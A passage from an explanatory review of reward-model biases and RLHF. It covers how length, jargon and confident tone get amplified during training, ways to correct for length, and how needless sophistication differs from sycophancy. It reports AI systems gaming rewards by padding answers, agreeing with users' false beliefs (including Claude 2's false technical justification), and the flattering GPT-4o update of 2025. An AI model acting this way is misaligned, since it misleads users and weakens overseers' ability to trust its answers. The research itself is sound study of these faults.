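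Reward models trained on older data still have this problem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on the earlier Skywork collection. It scored 42.4% on hard comparisons. A debiasing method raised this to 52.6% but lowered accuracy on easy comparisons from 87.6% to 82.0%. The four reward models in the jargon experiment were trained on the same version of the data, and one of them, with 27 billion parameters, scored 42.1% on hard comparisons.

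The jargon results therefore come from older reward models that were easily swayed by style. Newer ones may handle jargon better, but we can't tell from their *RM-Bench* scores. The benchmark varies only length and formatting, so a reward model could score 96% without penalizing jargon like "adipocyte lipolysis".

### Biases in newer reward models

A reward model that does well on one test of style can still have a different bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that averages 92.8% on *RM-Bench*. They compared correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then lengthened the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477.

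An older reward model had the usual length bias and chose the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer models were instead more likely to choose a wrong solution when the correct one was wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. The overcorrection resembles what happened to structure in the counterexample experiment, but here it also reduces accuracy.

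All five reward models were biased towards assertiveness. They significantly preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer was hedged in this way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Preferring a confident correct answer to a hesitant one is reasonable, but preferring a confident error encourages the assistant to leave out expressions of doubt. Hosking's crowdworkers had a similar weakness.

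### LLM judges

When LLM judges replace human labelers, the judges' preferences can enter training without any human choosing them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of pairs, the version with a list in about 76%, and the versions with emojis and with links in about 87% each.

Expecting an unbiased judge to choose the formatted answer only 50% of the time is too strict, even when both answers have the same content, because formatting can make that content easier to use. People in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, so a judge that often prefers lists may just share that preference. The results for emojis and links are harder to defend, because both were only slightly more common in the answers that people preferred in a large set of Chatbot Arena votes.

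Rating each quality separately may reduce the bias. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in a dataset for which GPT-4 had rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness one by one. They did not run the same comparisons with a single overall question, so other differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether LLM judges prefer difficult wording. GPT-4o wrote answers to questions about people's values, such as whether family is important, and rewrote each one in 16 styles. Two reward models and four LLM judges then chose between answers that took the same position. When given no information about the user, they mostly preferred the version that was longer, colder and harder to read, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured concise answers.

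Ghate and colleagues did not ask people which style they preferred, so these results show that the models prefer harder prose but not how far that preference differs from people's. The questions were also matters of opinion, for which a reader may want a fuller or more formal answer than for a question of fact. Still, models as different as a small reward model and a commercial LLM judge preferred harder prose, so the jargon result is less likely to be a quirk of one training set.

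## What optimisation does with a small preference for length

A reward model that favours longer or more difficult answers affects users only once a developer trains an assistant with it. Training can turn a slight preference in the reward model's scores into a strong tendency in the assistant's answers. Researchers have studied this effect most closely for length.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from longer answers. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had already learned from example answers and trained them further with reward models based on three public datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has no raters; a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with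 a prompt instructing it to make one of them unhelpful.

### Longer answers or better ones

After training, the models' answers earned higher rewards. A model can raise its reward by writing better answers of the same length, or by writing more of the long answers that the reward model already scored highly. To separate these two effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group.

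Here is an invented example with only two groups:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80, averaging 0.0 | 20, averaging 1.0 | 0.2 |
| After training | 20, averaging 0.1 | 80, averaging 1.1 | 0.9 |

The overall average rises by 0.7, but answers of the same length improve by only 0.1, so about 14% of the gain comes from something other than length.

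These are the real results:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before → after | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise among answers of similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain, because training lengthened the answers so much that few groups contained many answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack may look better partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

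This method counts any benefit of writing more as an effect of length. If a 200-token answer earns a higher reward because it explains something useful that a 100-token answer leaves out, the difference still counts as a gain from length. The split shows how the policy raised its rewards, but not whether the extra text helped the reader.

### A reward that counts only length

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

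reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly that length gets a reward of 1, and an answer half as long gets 0.5, whether or not it is true. Training still included the KL penalty.

The table gives win rates against the model each policy started from, on 500 test prompts per dataset. A rate of 50% means no improvement. Twelve simulated annotators, made by prompting OpenAI's language models, judged the responses. Average lengths in tokens are in brackets.

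| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance, so by this measure a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences did no better than counting tokens.

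On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote shorter answers than the longest-of-eight method and won more often, which doesn't fit the idea that the judges simply liked long answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out easy ways to add length, such as repetition, so the policy had to learn to write more descriptively. The results without the penalty support this on WebGPT and RLCD, but on Stack removing it made almost no difference.

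The experiment's best evidence of padding also comes from the WebGPT results, where the policy trained with the reward model wrote almost twice as much as the length-only policy but had about the same win rate.

The reward models were weak by current standards. The one for WebGPT picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, so the policy could learn little from it besides length. A better reward model would give the policy other ways to improve. The simulated annotators may also have favoured longer answers. The experiment therefore shows only that RLHF can amount to little more than training for length.

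The reward models had also amplified a fairly small tendency in their data. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT labels only 55.7% of the time. But among several answers to one prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Reinforcement learning can exaggerate the tendency again. Lambert's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β). Write t for 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty, and let g be any feature of an answer, such as its word count. The average of g under the best policy is

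average of g = Σ g(y) π₀(y) e^(t·r(y)) / Σ π₀(y) e^(t·r(y))

where the sums run over all possible answers y, and π₀ is the starting policy. Differentiating with respect to t gives

rate of change = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r)

The right-hand side is the covariance of the feature and the reward, among the answers the policy gives at that value of t. If longer answers tend to score higher, relaxing the penalty makes answers longer, whatever the reason for the higher scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use closely related results to explain why models come to agree with users' false beliefs, but their proofs cover any measurable feature. (They write β for what is 1/β here.)

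Suppose a model can give two equally correct answers to a question, one plain and one elaborate, and starts out equally likely to give either. Suppose also that raters choose the elaborate one 54.4% of the time, as they did with jargon in the Skywork training data, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18. The best policy gives the elaborate answer with probability σ(0.18/β):

| β | Share of elaborate answers |
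|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 85% |
| 0.05 | 97% |

The policy gives elaborate answers as often as raters chose them when β = 1. At β = 0.05, it almost never gives the plain answer, even though raters preferred that answer almost half the time.

The covariance rule gives a consistent result. When the two answers are equally likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18, or about 0.044, so the share of elaborate answers initially rises by about 4.4 percentage points for each unit of 1/β. The rise slows as the plain answer becomes rare.

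The example assumes that training reaches the best policy. Singhal and colleagues normally set β to 0.04, for which the formula gives 99%, but a real run that stops early will move less. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β from one project means little in another unless the rewards are on the same scale. The example also assumes that the reward model adds the same 0.18 to every elaborate answer. This is too simple for jargon, since the reward models tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose the answer with jargon in only about half of the controlled pairs.

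The result also depends on how likely the model was to give the elaborate answer before optimisation. If it initially gave that answer 10% of the time, the share at β = 0.1 would be 39% instead of 85%. If it started at 90%, the share would be 98%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that this dependence distorts the outcome even at β = 1, where the policy matches the reward model's preferences only if both answers were equally likely initially. If a model picked up an elaborate style in earlier training, a small reward for that style is therefore enough to maintain it.

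Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the change can depend on how hard the policy is optimised. Suppose every plain answer scores 1.0, while 90% of elaborate answers score 0.8 and the other 10% score 2.0. Elaborate answers score lower on average (0.92), so at β = 2 their share falls from 50% to 49.5%. With stronger optimisation, at β = 0.5, it rises to 57%, because the policy shifts towards the few elaborate answers that score 2.0. Optimisation can therefore make a style more common even when the reward model is neutral about it on average.

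Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N selection, can amplify tiny preferences even more. If half of a model's answers are elaborate and each of those scores even slightly above every plain one, the best of eight will be elaborate unless all eight are plain, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

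### Length-controlled win rates

LLM judges often favour longer answers too, so a developer who relies on them may mistake longer answers for better ones. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its makers found that a model could raise its win rate by writing more, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for length.

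As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

P(judge prefers the model) = σ(m + q + γd)

Here m is the term for the model, q is the term for the instruction, d is the difference in length and γ is the judge's preference for length. Setting d to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose m + q is 0.1 and the model's longer answers make γd equal to 0.5. The ordinary win rate is then σ(0.6), or 65%, while the length-controlled rate is σ(0.1), or 52%. LMSYS later adapted this method for Chatbot Arena's style control, as *What Wins a Vote?* notes.

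The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena's ranking did not yet adjust for length, so it still reflected its voters' taste for long answers. The higher correlation suggests that the LLM judge had rewarded length more than voters did, but it doesn't prove that the corrected score is free of length bias.

Length can still affect the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length requested from a Llama model moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. A model that has to write less also chooses different content, which a single length term can't capture. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates an answer's desirability, such as its correctness, from the amount of information it contains, which depends on length. Ignoring length entirely could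 therefore remove credit for useful information.

### Ways to correct a length bias

Early attempts to stop answers from growing had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, and leaving long answers out of training. Answers still grew in every run where training succeeded, and on two of the three datasets the length penalty stopped the policy from learning at all. They also tried removing preference pairs from the training data until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this shortened answers to 148 tokens and improved them, with a 57% win rate against standard training. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing.

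Newer methods try to separate length from quality instead of suppressing length everywhere. One approach estimates how much of the reward comes from length and removes that part. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They then trained the reward model to keep predicting human choices while making its scores as unrelated as possible to the network's predictions. The fitted curve of reward against length was steep up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so subtracting a fixed amount per token would correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

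With Qwen2.5-7B, the reward model's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs in which they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Some of the lost accuracy had probably come only from favouring length, but the test can't show how much, because people may have had good reasons to prefer the longer answers.

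Fein and colleagues corrected for length inside reward models. They averaged the difference between each model's internal activity on wordy and concise versions of correct solutions, then subtracted the component along this "length direction" from its activity on new answers. Average accuracy on a general test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, but when the corrected models chose the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

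Another approach is to train the reward model on counterfactual pairs of answers. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs of similar length but different content. The first kind trains the reward model not to give higher scores for extra words alone, and the second trains it to score answers on their content. They report less length bias and more concise answers from the trained policy. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples also made reward models choose the longer answer less often, but did not clearly improve the models' agreement with people.

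A reward model can also learn about length from explicit requests, but some reward models make little use of the question. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced every question with the words "empty prompt". A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still picked the preferred answer 58% of the time, the same as with the real questions. In 89% of pairs, it made the same choice with and without the real question. A reward model like this can't tell that a question is simple and needs only a short answer.

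One remedy keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. If the preferred answer has 80 words, the reward model learns to score it higher for the original question than for the same question with a 50-word limit. It learns to score the rejected answer higher when the prompt includes a length limit that the answer meets. The method failed when training used only one of these two kinds of example, because the reward model could learn that a length limit in the prompt should always lower the score, or always raise it.

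Cai and colleagues tested this on pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. The Llama model's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 72.4%. The method roughly doubles the training data, and they tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The policies they trained with reinforcement learning did better than policies trained with an uncorrected reward model, but still won fewer than half of their comparisons with the model they were measured against.

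Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the question decide how much length should count. Their reward model has three parts:

reward = quality + w × length reward

The first part scores quality, the second scores length, and the third takes only the prompt as input and sets the weight w. A request to "explain like I'm five" could receive a high weight, while a question about what makes garlic spicy could receive a low one. On WebGPT, two methods that reduced the effect of length for every question lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 59.1% and 57.9%, while the adaptive version raised it to 63.2%.

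This design comes closest to what simple questions need, but the test doesn't show that the model can identify simple questions, because Bu and colleagues divided their test pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by how much explanation each question needed. Their reward model made fewer errors than an uncorrected one on the "length-neutral" pairs (46.6% versus 64.2%) but more on the "length-sensitive" pairs (30.5% versus 19.5%).

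The table compares three of these methods with an uncorrected reward model. The last column shows how the length of a trained policy's answers changed.

| Method | Reward model accuracy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting and removing length (Zhao and colleagues) | 70.1% → 69.8% | −31% |
| Learning from requested lengths (Cai and colleagues) | 59.3% → 73.1% | −54% |
| Adapting to the question (Bu and colleagues) | 62.2% → 63.2% | −13% |

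These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the models, training algorithms and tests all differed. Cai and colleagues measured their large gain on a test designed so that favouring length doesn't help, while the other two studies used ordinary preference data, where favouring length does help.

### Why other style features can take over

Removing a reward for length leaves the rewards for jargon, formatting and confidence in place. If those features are equally common in long and short answers, training will keep increasing them as before. If they are more common in short answers, they may increase faster.

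Take an invented reward model that adds 0.01 for each word and 0.18 for jargon. A model can explain something in 40 plain words or in 20 words with jargon, and it starts out equally likely to do either. With β at 0.1, the results are:

| Treatment of length | Plain, 40 words | Jargon, 20 words | Share with jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 0.40 | 0.38 | 45% |
| Ignored | 0.00 | 0.18 | 86% |
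| Penalised by 0.01 per word | −0.40 | −0.02 | 98% |

The reward for length had limited jargon, because the plain explanation needed more words. Ignoring length makes answers shorter and more technical, and penalising it makes them even more so. A length penalty may also lead a model to compress its grammar, which makes prose dense even without jargon.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this kind of shift in real training runs, but towards confidence rather than jargon. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct using one of the newer Skywork reward models and a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a 0-to-1 scale, but its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions,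 fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right.

Without the penalty, the same training did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedging takes words, so a model penalised for length drops its expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to give higher scores to the confident tone that remains. This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, which might have other causes, such as having fewer words to work out an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The experiment used one small model and a blunt penalty, so gentler corrections may do less harm.

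A reward model can pass a test for length bias and still have this problem. Developers usually estimate the effect of length on a fixed set of answers, remove it, and check that similar answers no longer show it. But the trained policy writes different answers, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. The outcome of training also depends on the starting policy, which such a test leaves out.

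They found an example when they retested a method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates the effect of length from a batch of scored answers and subtracts it. With all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original bias towards longer ones. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the second result matters more for what a user sees.

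Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that a correction removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend testing each correction with at least two starting models and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers.

Some recent methods target several features at once. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds the units inside a reward model that respond most to five style features, holds those units at their median values, and reports no loss of accuracy. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses internal signals linked to style, which raised average accuracy by 7.3 points on *RM-Bench*'s hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for features that a reward model seems to reward for no good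 reason, then adds them to rejected answers to make new training pairs. This could catch a bias nobody had thought to measure. With the other two methods, a developer who corrects for length, lists and confidence but never measures jargon won't know whether jargon has increased.

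## How sophistication differs from sycophancy

The formula that turns a slight preference for length into a habit applies to any feature that raises the reward, including agreement with the user. An assistant that has learned to agree at the expense of truth or usefulness is sycophantic. Sycophancy and needless sophistication can both win approval without improving an answer, so it is easy to treat them as one fault. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of both in the same set of human preferences.

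### Agreement, authority and truth in human preferences

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, took 15,000 preference pairs from a public dataset that the company had used to train its models to be helpful. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or more authoritative. Each comparison gave a value φ of +1 if answer A had more of the feature, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted

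P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of the difference between two scores. Each weight α shows how much people rewarded a feature when the answers were equal on all the others. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature had a large effect. The strongest, matching the user's beliefs and biases, raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. An authoritative tone ranked second, truthfulness fifth, and "higher reading age", meaning rarer and more obscure words, ninth. Conciseness was near the bottom. GPT-4's instructions described authoritative answers as confident, commanding or forceful, possibly at the expense of nuance, which is close to what other researchers call assertiveness.

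The exact order of the features is uncertain. When Sharma and colleagues left out part of the data or hid one of the features, agreement with the user always ranked near the top, but an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. GPT-4 may also have mistaken confident answers for truthful ones, which would make those two features harder to distinguish.

The formula also assumes that the effects add up. If agreement alone wins 56% of the time and an authoritative tone alone wins 55%, the formula predicts that an answer with both wins 61%. The fitted weights therefore can't show whether people reward agreement more when it sounds authoritative.

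### Persuasive agreement against plain correction

Sharma and colleagues next tested whether people and reward models would choose a false answer that agreed with the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. In one, the user thinks the sun looks yellow from space. There were three kinds of reply:

- A bare correction of five to seven words, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me."
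- A full correction, which explains that the atmosphere scatters blue light and makes the sun look yellow from the ground.
- A sycophantic reply, which claims that the sun really is yellow and that filters on NASA's cameras make it look white.

The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest included "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest included the claim that people share more genes with their siblings than with their parents.

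The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the full correction above the sycophantic reply, but at the hardest level it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers compared only the full correction and the sycophantic reply, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

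The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because it comes from comparing a persuasive paragraph with a single short sentence. A reward model that rewarded only length and detail could produce the same result. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, but the hardest level had only about 33 misconceptions, so the true rate could be from about 30% to 60%. That comparison also favored the sycophantic replies, because the researchers generated 4,096 of them for each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, but did not select the corrections this way.

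The crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions. A crowdworker who chose the story about NASA's filters probably didn't choose it because it agreed with their own beliefs, and may simply have found the explanation convincing. This part of the experiment is therefore as much evidence about persuasive writing as about sycophancy.

### Selecting and training with the reward model

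If the reward model gives higher scores to sycophantic answers, stronger optimisation should make an assistant more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this by measuring three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means judging a text more kindly when the user says they like it. Answer sycophancy means changing an answer to fit one the user suggests. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, in this case attributing a famous poem to the wrong poet.

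When the reward model chose the best of up to 32 answers, answer sycophancy and mimicry fell. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose. In a model trained with an older reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, and mimicry showed no clear trend. All three kinds of sycophancy were present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

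The results may be mixed partly because the reward model also rewarded truth. Whether sycophancy grows would then depend on which answers the model has to choose from. But the reward model sometimes chose sycophantic replies over truthful ones. In another test, the researchers told a model to defend misconceptions and sampled 4,096 replies to each. For the hardest misconceptions, even a perfect judge would have had to choose a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time, because none of the sampled replies were truthful. The reward model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time.

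The researchers gave the same reward model a short introductory conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers, even if they contradicted the user. The model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT had begun to praise virtually any idea uncritically. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

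The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports results from removing the changes one at a time, so it's unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

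The update did well in OpenAI's usual pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well. On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

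The thumbs ratings come from users, while ordinary preference data comes from hired raters. A user who shares their own business plan has a stake in whether it is good, which a hired rater usually lacks, and may give a thumbs-up to praise that the rater would find absurd. An expert-sounding answer can impress either of them. Adding ratings from users should therefore increase the reward for sycophancy in particular.

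A recent user study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), fits this explanation. People who used an assistant designed to be objective rated it 0.7 to 0.8 points lower for respect, on a five-point scale, than other people rated the ordinary version or either of two sycophantic versions. The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, which may be why it scored as well as the two sycophantic ones.

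### Sycophancy in current models

Current models are still sycophantic, but measured rates vary widely with the test. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model played users who push for a particular answer over ten-turn conversations. An LLM judge checked whether the assistant had given in, offered undeserved praise or weighed the evidence unfairly. Across 390 scenarios, the failure rates of eight models ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

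These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured ones that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic estimates that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of real conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, with higher rates for relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). These figures depend on what an automatic classifier counted as sycophancy.

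Small changes in a question's wording also affect how often models agree with the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on choices with two reasonable options, such as what to name a cat. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better choice raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the models. But many newer models agreed less when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked neutrally. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on Luna". Newer models may have learned to resist one way of asking for approval without becoming less sycophantic in general. Agreeing about a cat's name is harmless, though, so these results show sensitivity to the user's preference more than inaccuracy.

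*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found that more capable models were less likely to reverse their position. Among 17 models, the reversal rate ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for the much smaller Mistral 7B.

Preference training is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from before any assistant training to the final release. Even the versions without assistant training moved towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and they moved further for a professor than for an unreliable source. They mostly kept their answer, though, when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with later training gave up correct answers more often than the model it started from.

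### Two different comparisons

To detect sycophancy, a researcher needs to compare answers to at least two prompts. The question stays the same, and only what the user reveals about their opinions or identity changes. To detect excess sophistication, the researcher compares one answer with what the user needs. For a factual question, the two can be written as

sycophancy = C(q, no view) − C(q, wrong view)

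excess sophistication = S(q, u) − N(q, u)

Here q is the question and u is what the user has revealed. C is how often the assistant answers correctly, S is how sophisticated its answers are, and N is how sophisticated they need to be. Suppose an assistant asked for the capital of Australia names Canberra 98% of the time when the user gives no view, but 80% of the time when the user suggests Sydney. Its sycophancy on that question is 18 percentage points. Excess sophistication can be large even when the user has revealed nothing.

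An assistant can move towards a user's view without being sycophantic. A professor's opinion about their own subject is evidence that a good assistant should take into account. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a claim to expertise. The answer must move towards that cue. The move must also make the answer less sound, for example by leaving out a necessary correction. The paper specifies that adapting the style alone does not meet the second condition.

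Sharma and colleagues give an example of sycophancy without sophistication. GPT-4 correctly said that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is hydrogen. When the user added that they thought it was nitrogen but weren't sure, GPT-4 agreed in two short, plain sentences.

The answer about "hemodynamic homeostasis" is sophisticated but not sycophantic, because the user asked about the benefits of exercise without giving an opinion that the answer could agree with.

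Another of Sharma and colleagues' examples combines sophistication with sycophancy. They asked Claude 2 to comment on a correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space. When the user said they liked the argument, Claude 2 called its main premise "accurate according to physics". When the user said they disliked it, Claude 2 said the argument rested on "a flawed premise" and made this verdict sound expert with a technical but false account of the wavelengths in sunlight.

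Sophistication is harder to distinguish from sycophancy when an assistant adapts its style to the user, for example by writing denser prose for someone who claims to be a professor. The denser style is a kind of flattery if it only makes the professor feel clever, but there is no bias if the professor reads it easily, because the added sophistication then matches a greater need for it.

Experts don't agree on such cases. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to 3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74. Subtler behaviours directed at the person, including copying the user's style and simplifying answers for people who seem less educated, averaged only 0.14. The list didn't include giving everyone needlessly complex answers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire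 for rating answers, measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, but not complexity.

### Is sophistication a kind of sycophancy?

Needless sophistication could reasonably be considered a form of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and needless jargon fits that definition if an assistant uses it because raters approved of it. Training could also strengthen jargon and agreement with the user in the same way, by rewarding a feature that people like whether or not the answer is right. And an elaborate answer can flatter someone who has stated no view by treating their question as deep.

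The main problem with this argument is that it defines sycophancy too broadly. Bold type, emojis, excessive hedging and most other faults that an assistant learns from human ratings can win approval without improving an answer. If these all counted as sycophancy, the word would mean little more than "a side effect of preference training". It would no longer specifically describe an assistant that tells one user an argument is sound and another that the same argument is flawed.

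The two faults also respond to different changes in the prompt, so they may need different remedies. If a developer deleted every statement of the user's opinion before the reward model scored an answer, the model would have much less chance to reward agreement, but it would reward jargon as much as before. A perfect correction for jargon would still let an assistant agree, in plain words, with a user who wrongly says that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen.

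Some evidence suggests that a preference for sophisticated answers can occur without a preference for sycophantic ones. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, the reward models chose jargon more often than people did but chose sycophantic answers less often. Pulipaka and colleagues found that telling models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy sharply, from 27.4% to 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The same instruction made models more likely to ignore or misrepresent users' feelings. For GPT-6 Astra, these failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% of a separate set of scenarios. A different prompt, which also asked for proportionate warmth, avoided most of this increase. The researchers did not measure jargon or length, so it is unknown whether either prompt made answers plainer.

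Sophistication and sycophancy can have different causes and still belong to the same family of faults. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) cites evidence that agreement and praise are separable inside language models, yet researchers call both sycophancy. In practice, the classification matters less than whether a test for one fault can detect the other. An assistant that is equally pompous with everyone would get a perfect score on a sycophancy test that changes only the user's opinion, which is a good reason to measure the two faults separately.

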